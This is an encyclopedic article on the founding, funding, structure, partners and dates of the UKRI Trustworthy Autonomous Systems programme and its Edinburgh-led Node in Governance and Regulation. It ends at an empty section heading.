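# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation: founding and place in the programme

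## How the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme came to be funded

The Node in Governance and Regulation (the Edinburgh node) was a consortium of six UK universities led by the University of Edinburgh. Its researchers studied how to govern machines and software that make decisions for themselves. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) describes their task as developing a new framework for "certification, assurance and legality", where assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is fit for its use. The consortium was one of six research groups, called nodes, in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. A hub at the University of Southampton coordinated the nodes.

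The programme's funding came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together the UK's seven research councils, Research England and the business-innovation agency Innovate UK. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of the seven councils, ran the programme on UKRI's behalf.

### Autonomous systems and the case for trust

Official definitions of an autonomous system varied slightly between documents. When UKRI announced the nodes, it described technologies, from software algorithms to robots, that make independent decisions "with varying levels of human control" and can learn and change their behaviour. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* uses the narrower phrase "little or no human control" and gives driverless cars, drones and smart devices as examples. In a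 later call for projects on responsibility, UKRI (2021) described systems that sense, reason and adapt, and included those that work alongside people. The common core is software or a machine that senses, decides and acts with little or no human control, which covers programs that diagnose disease as well as self-driving cars.

The 2021 call also contains the fullest account of why UKRI thought a lack of trust was an obstacle to the wider use of autonomous systems. UKRI wrote that industry already used these systems, but in specific, controlled conditions. Outside those conditions, a system is exposed to many more people and variables, and the potential for unexpected results becomes significant. Such results could cause serious harm and make the public less willing to accept autonomous systems, which could hold back their adoption across the UK.

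UKRI concluded that people need to trust autonomous systems and that the systems need to be "demonstrably trustworthy". These are separate conditions, since people can trust a machine that does not deserve it. A trustworthy system has to be engineered to work consistently and as expected, but in UKRI's view it also needs oversight and a suitable legal and social setting, so UKRI wanted lawyers and social scientists in the programme from the start. The reasoning is plausible but remains a premise, because the call's background section cites no survey and no case in which distrust, rather than cost or immature technology, kept a system off the market.

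### The Strategic Priorities Fund

UKRI paid for the programme from its £831 million Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF), which supported research across disciplines and funders. The government announced the Fund in its 2017 Industrial Strategy white paper. The idea goes back to the 2015 Nurse Review, which found that the UK research system was slow to respond to new problems, gave too little support to work between disciplines, and coordinated poorly with government. The Fund supported 34 programmes in two waves, according to *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), the consultancy Technopolis' final evaluation for UKRI. The first wave, in 2018, awarded £334 million to 15 programmes, and the second, in 2019, awarded £497 million to 19, including TAS.

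UKRI gave the Fund three aims, one for each of the Nurse Review's complaints. The first was agility, because research councils commit their budgets years ahead and have little room for anything new. The business case for the Fund argued that this most affected investments of roughly £10 million to £15 million. Projects of that size carry more risk and need more coordination than an ordinary grant. The Fund therefore offered a way to fund them between the government's periodic spending reviews. Of its 34 programmes, 28 received £10 million or more.

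The second aim was to promote multidisciplinary research. Researchers are wary of proposing work that spans several fields, partly because peer review is less reliable for it than for work within a single discipline. UKRI wanted to lower that risk for applicants and improve how funders assess such proposals. The third aim was to link UKRI's spending to research priorities that several government departments shared.

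Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), the technical annex to the same study, lists EPSRC as lead of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, with Innovate UK, the Science and Technology Facilities Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council as partners. The government departments involved were the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport and the department then responsible for digital policy. TAS is one of eight second-wave programmes that the annex links to all three of the fund's aims. At £33.9 million, it was the sixth largest of the nineteen and well above the £10 million to £15 million band, though the hub alone would have fallen within it.

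SPF funds belonged to no single council or department, so Technopolis calls them "neutral". Councils told the evaluators that they were less possessive of SPF programmes than of their usual business, and less concerned with securing a share for themselves. This removed an obvious source of dispute over who should pay for a subject that needed engineers, lawyers and philosophers in one team.

The chief scientific advisers of government departments began the selection for the second wave by comparing their own priorities with about 80 possible council bids. They found about 50 that matched and narrowed these to a list of 18 over further meetings. Fourteen of the nineteen winning programmes came from that list, but it is unclear from these figures whether TAS was one of them. A panel made the final choice by discussion, without the scoring and ranking that UKRI had first intended. Technopolis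 found little mention of the Fund's aims in the minutes.

Bidders also complained that they had too little time. As a result, according to Technopolis, they tended to put forward well-developed ideas that were already "looking for a home". EPSRC already had a collection of such ideas.

### From a Big Idea to a bid

EPSRC had started that collection, the Big Ideas initiative, by May 2018. In *EPSRC Big Ideas*, Jordanous (2018) forwarded the launch text to an online forum for computational creativity researchers. EPSRC wanted adventurous ideas from the research community, particularly in fundamental and multidisciplinary research. It had no dedicated budget for them and stated that the exercise was not a call for proposals. Ideas it favoured would inform its strategy and might later attract investment.

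UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative* gives TAS as the example of a submission that grew into a successful SPF bid, worth £33 million. UKCRC's *Minutes of the 52nd meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2019) include an EPSRC update from October 2019 that already describes the programme as a Big Ideas submission that had become a funding opportunity. The hub competition was open by then, so it took about a year and a half at most to get from submission to open call.

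The original two-sentence pitch is still in the Ideas Bank, the public list within UKRI's *Big Ideas initiative*. According to the pitch, systems increasingly have to decide and act on their own, and people will never trust them to be safe, reliable, resilient and ethical without fundamental advances in their "design, development, verification and validation". The programme summary in the Technopolis annex repeats those four adjectives and most of the quoted phrase, so the central claim seems to have changed little between the pitch and the funded programme.

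It is unknown who wrote the TAS idea. Nine of the thirteen entries in the Ideas Bank list a person to contact, but the TAS entry lists only the hub, which did not exist when the idea was submitted. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) calls the investment "community-led", which is consistent with the general design of Big Ideas but does not identify anyone. UKRI says that researchers and businesses initiated some entries, while EPSRC staff helped to create others.

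TAS's route through EPSRC is also hard to reconstruct. By 2023, UKRI described a process in which an internal panel picks out promising ideas, the submitter develops them with EPSRC's help, and a science, engineering and technology board then assesses them. EPSRC announced that board only in June 2019 and was still recruiting members while the hub competition was open, so the TAS idea probably followed a less formal path.

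Submitting a Big Idea gave no claim to the funding that followed, so whoever proposed TAS would have had to compete for it like everyone else. EPSRC expects to award funding that results from a Big Idea through open competition with peer review. UKRI warns that there is "no guarantee" that the original submitter will benefit, although it considers submitters well placed to compete. Iain Todd of the University of Sheffield, who led a separate idea, on materials research, told UKRI that for him the exercise "was not about the funding".

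### The two competitions

UKRI split the programme into a hub and a set of nodes and held a separate competition for each, beginning with the hub. A one-day town hall meeting on 18 October 2019 introduced the plan to researchers, companies and government. In UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* for the later responsibility call, EPSRC staff wrote that the meeting was meant to raise awareness and encourage new collaborations, so that bids would meet the multidisciplinary condition. The hub call, which the drone industry body ARPAS-UK reproduced, lists the town hall as a coming event and already gives the hub's budget and start date. The EPSRC staff's statement that the wider programme "was developed following" the meeting can therefore be true only of the details.

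ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* gives the full terms of the funding call. UKRI offered up to £11.7 million for one hub, for up to four years from 1 June 2020. Applicants had to submit an outline by 12 December 2019, and an external panel decided which of them could write a full proposal. Full proposals then went to postal peer review, in which specialists send written assessments, and to an interview. Applicants did not have to attend the town hall meeting, and attending gave them no advantage.

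The competition for nodes opened as outlines for the hub fell due. The University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019), a funding notice for the university's researchers, is dated 12 December 2019, the day of the hub deadline. UKRI held a webinar for node applicants on 8 January 2020, and their outlines were due on 20 February. Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* describes funding of up to £20.5 million for seven nodes, at about £3 million each, for about 42 months from 1 October 2020. Each node would cover one of seven topics: trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. Researchers from any discipline that UKRI supports could lead a bid. As with the hub, an external panel sifted the outlines and invited the best applicants to submit full proposals.

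Because of the overlap, node applicants had to promise close collaboration with a hub whose leaders UKRI had not yet chosen. Southampton's win became public only on 4 June 2020, when the university published *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Southampton had bid with the University of Nottingham and King's College London. The £12 million in the title is the call's £11.7 million rounded up.

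UKRI announced the nodes on 28 October 2020, according to Research Professional News. They had been due to start four weeks earlier, on a date that EPSRC's *Research Community Update* (2020) had described as fixed. There were six nodes instead of seven, with none on responsibility, and Edinburgh was given the node on governance and regulation.

### What the figures mean

Both budgets are stated "at 80% fEC", where fEC stands for full economic cost. This is the whole cost of a university project, including salaries, equipment and a share of buildings and central services. EPSRC normally pays 80% of it, and the university finds the rest.

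The £20.5 million for the seven nodes averages about £2.9 million each, slightly less than the £3 million in the call. If that grant covers 80% of the full economic cost, the full cost is about £3.7 million per node, of which each node's universities would have to cover roughly £0.7 million. The same node could therefore be reported as a £2.9 million, £3 million or £3.7 million project.

The totals for the whole programme vary too, over a narrower range.

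| Programme total | Who gives it |
|---|---|
| £33 million | UKRI, announcing the nodes; University of Southampton; King's College London |
| £33.7 million | UKRI, in the 2021 responsibility call |
| £33.9 million | Technopolis, in the list of SPF awards |
| £34 million | Research Professional News |

Rounding accounts for most of the difference between the totals in the table. Both of the precise figures round to £34 million, so the familiar £33 million is rounded down. Full economic cost does not explain the spread, because the hub and node budgets add up to £32.2 million at the 80% rate and about £40 million at full cost. Every total in the table must therefore refer to UKRI's contribution alone.

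Of the two precise figures, £33.9 million is better supported as the original award. It comes from a list of all the Fund's awards, whose nineteen second-wave entries total £496.8 million, in line with the £497 million that Technopolis reports for the wave. However, the total would be almost the same with £33.7 million, UKRI's own figure from 2021, so this check does not rule that figure out. A small cut after the award would explain the difference, but neither UKRI nor Technopolis mentions one.

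## The hub and the six nodes

The hub was responsible for coordinating the TAS programme, while each of the six nodes worked on a single theme. The hub's grant of £11.7 million was about four times the size of a node's. The grant also paid for research, so the hub was itself a large research group.

### The hub's work

Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, directed the hub, which Southampton ran with Nottingham and King's College London. On its project page, the University of Southampton gives the aim as autonomous systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Horizon, a digital economy research institute at Nottingham, called the hub the programme's "shop window" and expected work to begin in September 2020, three months after the start date planned in the hub call.

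Stuart Middleton, a Southampton computer scientist on the hub's defence and security committee, described the hub's plans in slides from early 2021. The hub would run four kinds of research project, which differed mainly in who could take part. Agile projects were for the hub's own universities and their partners, while integrator projects also included the rest of the TAS network, such as the nodes. Any UK research organisation could apply for a pump-priming project, which provided a small grant to start new work. For its grand challenges, the hub would collect ideas from researchers anywhere in the world, and the best might lead to new UKRI funding calls.

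The hub drew in outsiders mainly through pump-priming grants. These were to be worth £50,000 to £150,000 each, with two calls a year. They could support an early-career researcher testing an idea, for example, or a project led by a company. Middleton puts the total at up to £5 million in full economic cost. UKRI's 80% share of that is the £4 million reported by King's College London. Middleton expected the money to support between 25 and 80 projects over four years.

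Besides research, the hub had an engagement programme and a skills programme. The engagement staff worked with policymakers, organisations that might adopt autonomous systems, and the public, partly through artists. By February 2021 the hub had 78 industry partners, 18 more than at its launch. The skills programme included a network for doctoral students, a "Syllabus Lab" to write training material, and internships and fellowships in industry.

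### Six themes and their boundaries

Each node was a separate grant to its own team. When UKRI announced the six in October 2020, it wrote that they would "work closely" with the hub, and it named these leaders:

| Theme | Lead at launch | University at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
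| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |

Corinne May-Chahal took over from Suri at Lancaster in April 2024, according to the security node's final report (TAS-S, 2024).

A map in Middleton's slides groups the programme's topics under the design of a system, its operation and its acceptance by society. He marks governance and regulation in all three groups, but most often under acceptance, which contains regulation, certification, policy, ethics and accountability. Verification and validation, meaning checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, come under design.

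The verifiability and governance themes overlapped in certification. Engineers can test a system or prove things about it, but a regulator still has to decide how much evidence is enough and who is responsible for the system if the evidence is wrong. The functionality theme made certification harder still because its researchers studied systems that adapt, and such a system may change so much after it is certified that the certificate no longer describes it.

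The boundaries between themes were loose. Researchers in the security node, at Lancaster, came from law and sociology as well as computer science, and part of their work concerned the ethical, legal and social issues that autonomous systems raise. Writing standards is also a form of governance, and according to TAS-S, the node contributed, through the British Standards Institution, to ISO 39003, an international standard on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles published in August 2023.

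### The missing node on responsibility

UKRI did not explain why the seventh theme, responsibility, had no node, either when it announced the other six nodes or when it returned to the subject a few months later. The University of Edinburgh still referred to seven nodes, the original number, in its 2020 announcement, as did King's College London on a page dated April 2022.

In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate competition for research on responsibility. It offered up to £3 million for up to four projects, at £400,000 to £700,000 each, to run for 30 months from 1 January 2022. EPSRC led the call with the Arts and Humanities Research Council and the Economic and Social Research Council.

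The £3 million is about what the original call had offered for one node, so UKRI probably reused the missing node's money. The programme's total supports this. The original calls had budgeted £11.7 million for the hub and £20.5 million for all seven nodes, so another £3 million would have raised the total to £35.2 million. UKRI still gave the total as £33.7 million in the responsibility call, which would cover the new projects only if one node's share was unspent. This is an inference, because the call does not mention an unfilled node.

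UKRI wanted new ways to design systems so that people could trace responsibility for a system's decisions and failures. It told applicants to treat this separately from "responsible research and innovation", a general approach to research that considers its social effects. It also distinguished several kinds of responsibility, including moral responsibility, legal liability and the duties that come with a role.

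At least three projects won funding. Sean Riley interviewed their leaders in *AI & Taking Responsibility*, an episode of the hub's podcast recorded in May 2023.

Lars Kunze of the University of Oxford led Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS), which studied how change affects autonomous systems. An argument that a system is safe may stop being sound if the system learns after its release or the world around it changes. Kunze's team generated rare driving situations that ordinary training data miss and tested driving software on them in a simulator. The team was also studying what a driving test for autonomous vehicles should contain, a question for both regulators and engineers.

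At the University of York, Ibrahim Habli led Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS). High-risk industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments supported by evidence, to show that something is safe enough. Habli's team wanted to build similar cases for responsibility, setting out who is responsible for an outcome, why, and in what circumstances. That required agreed definitions, so lawyers and philosophers worked on them with the engineers. The team planned to turn the results into methods for designing systems and investigating accidents, and to try them on examples from diabetes care, driving and manufacturing.

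The third project, Making Systems Answer, was based at the University of Edinburgh under the philosopher Shannon Vallor. It began with what philosophers call the responsibility gap, the problem that when an AI system causes harm, there may be nobody whom it seems fair to blame. We normally hold people morally responsible only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. An AI system does not have that kind of knowledge or control, and the people who deploy it may not have enough of either.

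Vallor told Riley that such gaps are much older than AI. People often act without fully knowing why, and others hold them responsible for things they did not control in the moment. In her view, people become more responsible over time by answering to one another for what they do. Her team therefore set out to use focus groups in health, government and finance to learn what answers people expect, and then to design software that would help organisations give those answers. By "systems" she meant the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself, and she did not claim that software could be answerable on its own.

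One objection to this approach is that explaining a harm well does not give an organisation the means to prevent it. Vallor's comparison with people is a partial reply, since people are already blamed for some things they did not fully control. But the comparison does not settle the harder question of how far blame should extend when a company has chosen to deploy a system it cannot fully control.

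Making Systems Answer was separate from the Edinburgh node, despite its location. It had a different leader and its own grant of just over £559,000, according to Paul's article *Edinburgh Uni Research Seeks to Build Trust in Autonomous Machines* on the technology news site DIGIT. Its outside partners included the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate, the NHS AI Lab and the software company SAS. It began in January 2022, more than a year after the node.

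### How closely the parts were tied

The clearest formal ties are in UKRI's conditions for the responsibility grants. Each project had to remain aligned with the programme, work in "strategic partnership with the Nodes and the Hub", and carry the programme's name in its title. A project needed UKRI's consent to change its spending plan, which would depend on spending across all the associated grants. EPSRC could review a project at any time and reduce or end its funding.

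However, these powers belonged to the funder. Projects had to supply UKRI with monitoring information, and an external board advised UKRI on how to manage the programme. The conditions gave the hub no say over a project's money, and required a signed collaboration agreement only between the organisations within a single grant. The nodes probably had similar terms, since the same fund paid for them and their applicants had promised to collaborate closely with the hub. If so, the hub had to coordinate the nodes by persuading them, and could offer its own project money as an incentive.

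Some joint work did follow, including DAISY, a prototype system in which a robot helps to assess patients arriving at an accident and emergency department. The universities of York and Southampton developed it with a hospital trust in Yorkshire, and Calinescu, who led the resilience node, was among its presenters. RAILS relied on a York researcher for its work on safety arguments. Both are better evidence of integration than a shared logo, because researchers from different parts of the programme, or from different universities within it, had to produce something together.

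The security node (TAS-S), however, looks fairly self-contained. It lists 34 academics and professionals over its lifetime, all under Lancaster or Cranfield universities. It had its own website and branding, and it reports 62 publications. One would expect this of a separately funded research group, and one node is not enough to judge all six. Overall, the nodes appear to have been loosely connected, working together when a project gave them reason to.

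### The London showcase and Responsible AI UK

The programme presented its results at the Institution of Engineering and Technology in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The hub organised the event by area of use, so most sessions mixed people from the hub, the nodes and the responsibility projects. A panel on transport, for example, had speakers from Lancaster, York, Bristol, Oxford and the Law Commission of England and Wales. The event also had 26 exhibition stands, on subjects from robot wheelchairs to an AI that plays folk music.

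According to UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the event's programme, governance and regulation had its own session, a panel on AI regulation chaired by Stuart Anderson of the University of Edinburgh. The speakers included Ramamoorthy, the node's leader, two researchers from King's College London, and officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Military Aviation Authority. The hub had its own policy specialists, so Edinburgh was not alone in working on the subject. Ramamoorthy's place on a panel with people who write and apply rules is weak evidence that the node influenced them.

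Ramchurn said the showcase offered a look at the programme's "early results", and some of the work continued after it. The responsibility projects were due to run until mid-2024, and the security node until October.

A successor, Responsible AI UK, had already begun on 1 May 2023, ten months before the showcase, with £35 million from UKRI. Ramchurn became its chief executive. Its annual report for 2023–24, *Vision to Reality*, shows that several colleagues moved into similar roles. Joel Fischer, the hub's research director, took charge of research. Kate Devlin, who had directed the hub's engagement work, became deputy chair of public engagement and policy. Angela Westley, who had managed the hub's operations, became head of operations.

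None of the six original node leaders is among the 16 people in the leadership team introduced in the report, so continuity in leadership came mainly through the hub. Governance remained a theme, however. After consultations across the UK, Responsible AI UK chose AI law, governance and regulation in an international context as one of its three main research themes.

Responsible AI UK also kept the hub's mix of research, skills and public engagement, but it ran its own funding calls, whereas UKRI had chosen the TAS nodes in a UKRI competition. It reported that it had put more than £17 million into projects, over four times the hub's pump-priming budget. Awarding the grants itself gave it more control over its projects than the TAS hub had over the nodes.

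Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, treats the hub as a model and discusses how to create a lasting international equivalent. But it describes moving the methods of projects such as TAS into large-scale industrial practice as "a significant challenge". The hub's former director leads one of the two organisations behind the paper, so the paper's praise for the hub carries less weight than this admission.

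### The 2026 evaluation

Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), an outside assessment, came out in April 2026. The evaluators assessed the whole fund, so TAS appears only in passing. It was not one of the eight programmes they examined in case studies, and none of their findings about TAS is about a particular node.

Technopolis's most concrete finding is that the Department for Transport used information from the hub in developing its 2025 *Transport AI Action Plan*, which sets out how the department means to use AI and encourage it across the transport sector. The evidence for this and similar examples came from interviews with government representatives, who were in a position to know. However, Technopolis does not identify the information or the part of the plan that it shaped, and the evidence does not show that any particular node contributed.

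Government interviewees also pointed to a link between the hub and Good Systems, an American research programme on responsible AI. The relationship continued after TAS through Responsible AI UK.

UKRI had wanted the programme to bring disciplines together, and Technopolis also measured how many disciplines each research team combined. It compared the range of fields in which team members had previously published with the world average for similar research, set at 1. Habli's responsibility project at York scored 3.3, the seventh-highest score in the evaluators' table of leading projects from across the fund, and was the only TAS project listed. The nodes' absence from the table is weak evidence of how multidisciplinary they were, because the method required at least three researchers with traceable publications and covered only 260 of the fund's 852 listed grants.

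## The Edinburgh node's universities, partners, money and dates

The Edinburgh node brought together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists from six universities: Edinburgh, King's College London, Nottingham, Heriot-Watt, Glasgow and Sussex. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a professor in Edinburgh's School of Informatics and a member of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, led it.

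King's and Nottingham also helped to run the hub, and Heriot-Watt led the trust node, so the Edinburgh node had some personal links with the rest of the programme. The University of Edinburgh's *Previous Seminars and events* lists Joel Fischer of the hub and Helen Hastie of the trust node among the Edinburgh node's speakers.

### The researchers and their fields

The node divided its work into four "pillars": legal and social studies, studies of responsibility and causation, computational tools, and design ethnography. The University of Edinburgh's *Research* sets these out on the node's website. Most of the named researchers fit fairly clearly into one pillar.

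Burkhard Schafer and Lachlan Urquhart led the legal and social research, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation*. Schafer studied how to build legal rules and human values into autonomous systems. He also surveyed existing ways of governing such systems to anticipate new harms and choose suitable responses. Urquhart studied the principles that make a system trustworthy and how developers could apply them, aiming to produce a "trustworthy by design toolkit".

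Hana Chockler, a computer scientist at King's College London, led the work on causation. Her method, structural causal reasoning, models how factors influence one another, so an investigator can ask whether an outcome would have changed if one of them had been different. In the college's *King's expertise in causal reasoning furthering research in Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2020), Chockler said she hoped to bring this method into law and policymaking. Regulators and developers would use it to trace the chain of human, institutional and technical causes behind a failure. They could then measure how far each cause was responsible, and regulators could predict the effects of a rule change.

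The philosopher Shannon Vallor was to develop a framework that combined the moral, legal, professional and organisational responsibilities involved in governing a system with those of its developers, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. She later led Making Systems Answer, which shared much of its subject with the node.

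The computational tools relied on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking that software meets its specification, and on software that processes human language. Besides Ramamoorthy, the University of Edinburgh's online research record lists five co-investigators, all from informatics: Vaishak Belle, Alan Bundy, Paul Jackson, Alex Lascarides and Ajitha Rajan. The record omits three other Edinburgh staff, Schafer, Urquhart and Vallor, whom the Law School and the Futures Institute describe as co-investigators.

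Andrew Ireland, a co-investigator at Heriot-Watt, brought similar technical expertise. His research group combines formal models with ordinary engineering methods and simulation to anticipate accidents, according to Heriot-Watt University's *High-integrity software-intensive systems*. The research associates at Edinburgh included Mattias Appelgren, Yuhui Lin and Craig Innes. The University of Edinburgh's *Research projects within AIAI* (2024), a list of projects at one of its AI institutes, names them alongside Ramamoorthy and Bundy.

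Design ethnographers observe how people live and work, and use what they learn to improve the design of technology. Their research was meant to inform all the node's other work. Nottingham probably supplied much of this ethnography. Glenn McGarry of Nottingham gave a node seminar on what early adopters of AI had learned about governing it. He also wrote with Urquhart and Andy Crabtree on how to bring legal questions into the design of autonomous systems.

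Design Informatics, another Edinburgh research institute, lists that paper among several on its project page, *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*. In 2022 Schafer, Urquhart, Ireland and Lin also worked with others to write two papers on software to support legal reasoning in the design of AI-driven vehicles.

Edinburgh's list of AI projects includes the university's school of social and political science among the node's members, and the 2020 announcement refers to social studies of information technology, but neither names a social scientist. Both documents also include Glasgow and Sussex, without naming any of their researchers or describing their share of the work.

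### Project partners

The University of Edinburgh named 20 project partners when it announced the node in 2020. Project partners are outside organisations that support a grant, for example with advice, data or staff time, but do not help run it as the six universities did.

Four of the partners were public bodies. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates aviation in the UK, took part through its Innovation Hub. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the National Physical Laboratory maintains the UK's measurement standards. NASA's Ames Research Center in California works on aeronautics and space technology.

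The CAA was the only regulator among the 20 partners. This suited the node's planned case study of drones flying beyond their operator's sight. But the node also planned case studies in medicine and social care, and no regulator in either field was a partner.

The large firms included the defence companies BAE Systems and Thales, as well as Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA. The engineering consultancy Altran UK and MSC Software, which makes engineering simulation software, were also partners.

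Three smaller companies specialised in assurance and verification. Adelard, founded in 1987, advises clients on safety, security and risk. D-RisQ makes tools that automatically check safety-critical software and produce proof that it complies with recognised standards. Imandra first developed its verification technology to find glitches and unfair behaviour in financial algorithms. These companies already sold services similar to what the node wanted to develop, so they could judge whether its tools were useful and also stood to gain from them.

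The health and care partners were the Digital Health & Care Innovation Centre, which receives public funding to connect Scottish universities with businesses; the Advanced Care Research Centre, which is linked to the insurer Legal & General; and Optos, which makes eye-imaging equipment. The remaining partners were Ethical Intelligence, an ethics consultancy; Craft Prospect, a satellite company; Vector Four; and the Scottish Informatics and Computer Science Alliance, a collaboration of 14 Scottish universities.

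The University of Edinburgh's undated *Partners* page on the node's website lists 18 names. Altran, MSC Software and Vector Four are missing, and the consultancy Capgemini is new. Capgemini took over Altran in 2020, so it is probably the same partner under a new owner. The page gives no reason for the other two absences. Legal & General and the CAA appear under their own names, without mention of the research centre or the Innovation Hub.

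An archived project page from Design Informatics has the same 18 names and the same mistake as the node's list, calling the National Physical Laboratory the "National Physical Library". One list was probably copied from the other, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

The organisations on these lists agreed to be associated with the node, but they did not necessarily give money, data or staff time. On the node's partner page, only the entries for Ethical Intelligence and Optos mention the project, and the rest are general company descriptions. Ethical Intelligence wanted to help define the case studies and give researchers access to data. Optos wanted to understand how trust in autonomous systems depends on the relations between patients, practitioners and regulators. Neither entry reports any work the companies had done.

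The seminar list is better evidence of contact. Of its 23 talks, five were by people from partner organisations:

| Partner | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Adelard | Robin Bloomfield | Assurance methods and the effect of AI on regulation |
| BAE Systems | Jane Fenn | Changes in aerospace standards and regulation |
| D-RisQ | Colin O'Halloran | Verification of safety-critical aerospace software |
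| National Physical Laboratory | Andre Burgess | Assurance of autonomous ships and boats |
| Thales | Peter Davies | The uses and limits of simulators |

All five subjects were close to the node's work, so these partners at least shared relevant expertise. But a talk is a small commitment, and organisations that were not partners, such as the insurer AXA, also sent speakers. Nobody from the CAA, the only regulator among the partners, appears on the list, though it may have helped in other ways.

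### The £3.2 million award

The headline of the university's 2020 announcement gives the project's value as £3.2 million, while according to the text each node would receive "just over £3 million" from UKRI. The two figures are compatible, but the announcement does not make clear whether £3.2 million is UKRI's payment or the full economic cost.

The £3.2 million is more likely to be UKRI's payment than the full cost. If it were the full cost, UKRI's usual 80% share would have been about £2.6 million, well short of the "just over £3 million" in the same announcement. The programme's total also supports this reading. Subtracting £11.7 million for the hub and £3 million for the responsibility projects from £33.7 million or £33.9 million leaves £19.0 million to £19.2 million, or about £3.2 million for each of the six nodes. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that the nodes received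 equal amounts and that the total covered nothing else.

On this reading, the full economic cost was about £4 million, and the universities had to contribute about £0.8 million of it. The announcement does not show how the six universities divided the money.

The grant's reference number was EP/V026607/1. Heriot-Watt University gives this number beside the node's full name. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), a research paper, lists it among seven EPSRC grants in its acknowledgements. Six of the seven numbers begin with EP/V026, as one would expect if EPSRC had registered the six node grants together.

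The investment firm Baillie Gifford separately funded a PhD studentship, although the Edinburgh Futures Institute announced it as a post that the institute would fund. The institute supported the post together with Edinburgh's School of Informatics and its School of Philosophy, Psychology and Language Sciences. Vallor was to be the main supervisor and Ramamoorthy the second.

The student would help identify the legal, ethical and computational factors that developers and regulators need to consider, and then help build Vallor's responsibility framework. The post was due to begin in the 2021/22 academic year. A student who started in autumn 2021 would have had about two and a half years before the node's planned end in April 2024, less than a PhD usually takes. The studentship was privately funded, so it did not have to end with the grant.

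### When the funding ended

The sources agree that the grant began on 1 November 2020, a month later than UKRI had planned in its call for nodes. They give four different end dates:

| Source | End date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design Informatics | 30 April 2023 | 30 months |
| Horizon, Nottingham | 20 April 2024 | Just under 42 months |
| University of Edinburgh, research record | 30 April 2024 | 42 months |
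| University of Edinburgh, list of AI projects | 31 October 2024 | 48 months |

The best-supported end date is 30 April 2024. The node planned its work in two phases of 24 and 18 months, or 42 months in total. Counting from 1 November 2020, the first phase would have ended on 31 October 2022 and the second on 30 April 2024. UKRI's call had also offered about 42 months of funding, so the late start seems to have moved the whole grant back by a month without shortening it.

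Two of the other dates look like typing errors. Horizon's date differs from 30 April 2024 by a single digit, and grants rarely end on the 20th of a month. The Design Informatics date has the right day and month but is a year too early, which would have left only six months for the 18-month second phase.

The October date is harder to dismiss, because it is exactly six months after the planned end and could reflect an extension, though none is confirmed. The university published the list containing this date on 22 November 2024, when the true end date should have been known. The security node also ran until October 2024, so UKRI may have given more than one node extra time. But the list contains at least one error, since it counts five nodes in the programme instead of six. It also doesn't mention an extension, and the university's research record still marks the project as finished on 30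 April.

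## What the node set out to do, and what the record shows

The Edinburgh node began from what it saw as a weakness in existing rules, which assume that a person is in charge of an automated system and can step in. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project* (2020) gives the example of aircraft autopilot. Autopilot gives a plane limited autonomy, but much of the regulatory framework still depends on a pilot who can foresee every situation and take control at any time.

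### Why the assumption weakens

With a pilot on board, a regulator can certify the autopilot for the conditions it can handle and license the pilot to deal with everything else. This works only if the pilot notices that something is wrong, understands it and has time to act.

All of that becomes harder as the machine makes more of the decisions. A person who rarely has to intervene pays less attention and loses practice, and a system that decides in a fraction of a second may leave no time to object. If one operator oversees several machines, or a machine has no operator, nobody may be available to handle situations the designers didn't foresee.

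Liability then becomes uncertain, and there is a responsibility gap of the kind Vallor's project studied. The fault might lie with the manufacturer, a software supplier, or the company that chose to use the system somewhere unsuitable. Accountability is also weaker, since the operator may be unable to explain why the system acted as it did. Certification is harder because the regulator now needs evidence of how the system handles unusual situations that the pilot used to handle.

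The university added that systems in healthcare and social care also have to meet standards such as fairness and lack of bias. These are hard to turn into a technical specification because people disagree about, for example, what a fair diagnostic system would do.

The Law Commission of England and Wales later reached a similar conclusion about aviation. In April 2026 it recommended changes to let remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft fly lawfully, and as safely as crewed ones. According to its *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026), the law also needs proper ways to assign civil and criminal liability when things go wrong. This supports the node's diagnosis, at least for aviation, and means the gap was still open two years after the grant's planned end.

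### Governance designed with the system

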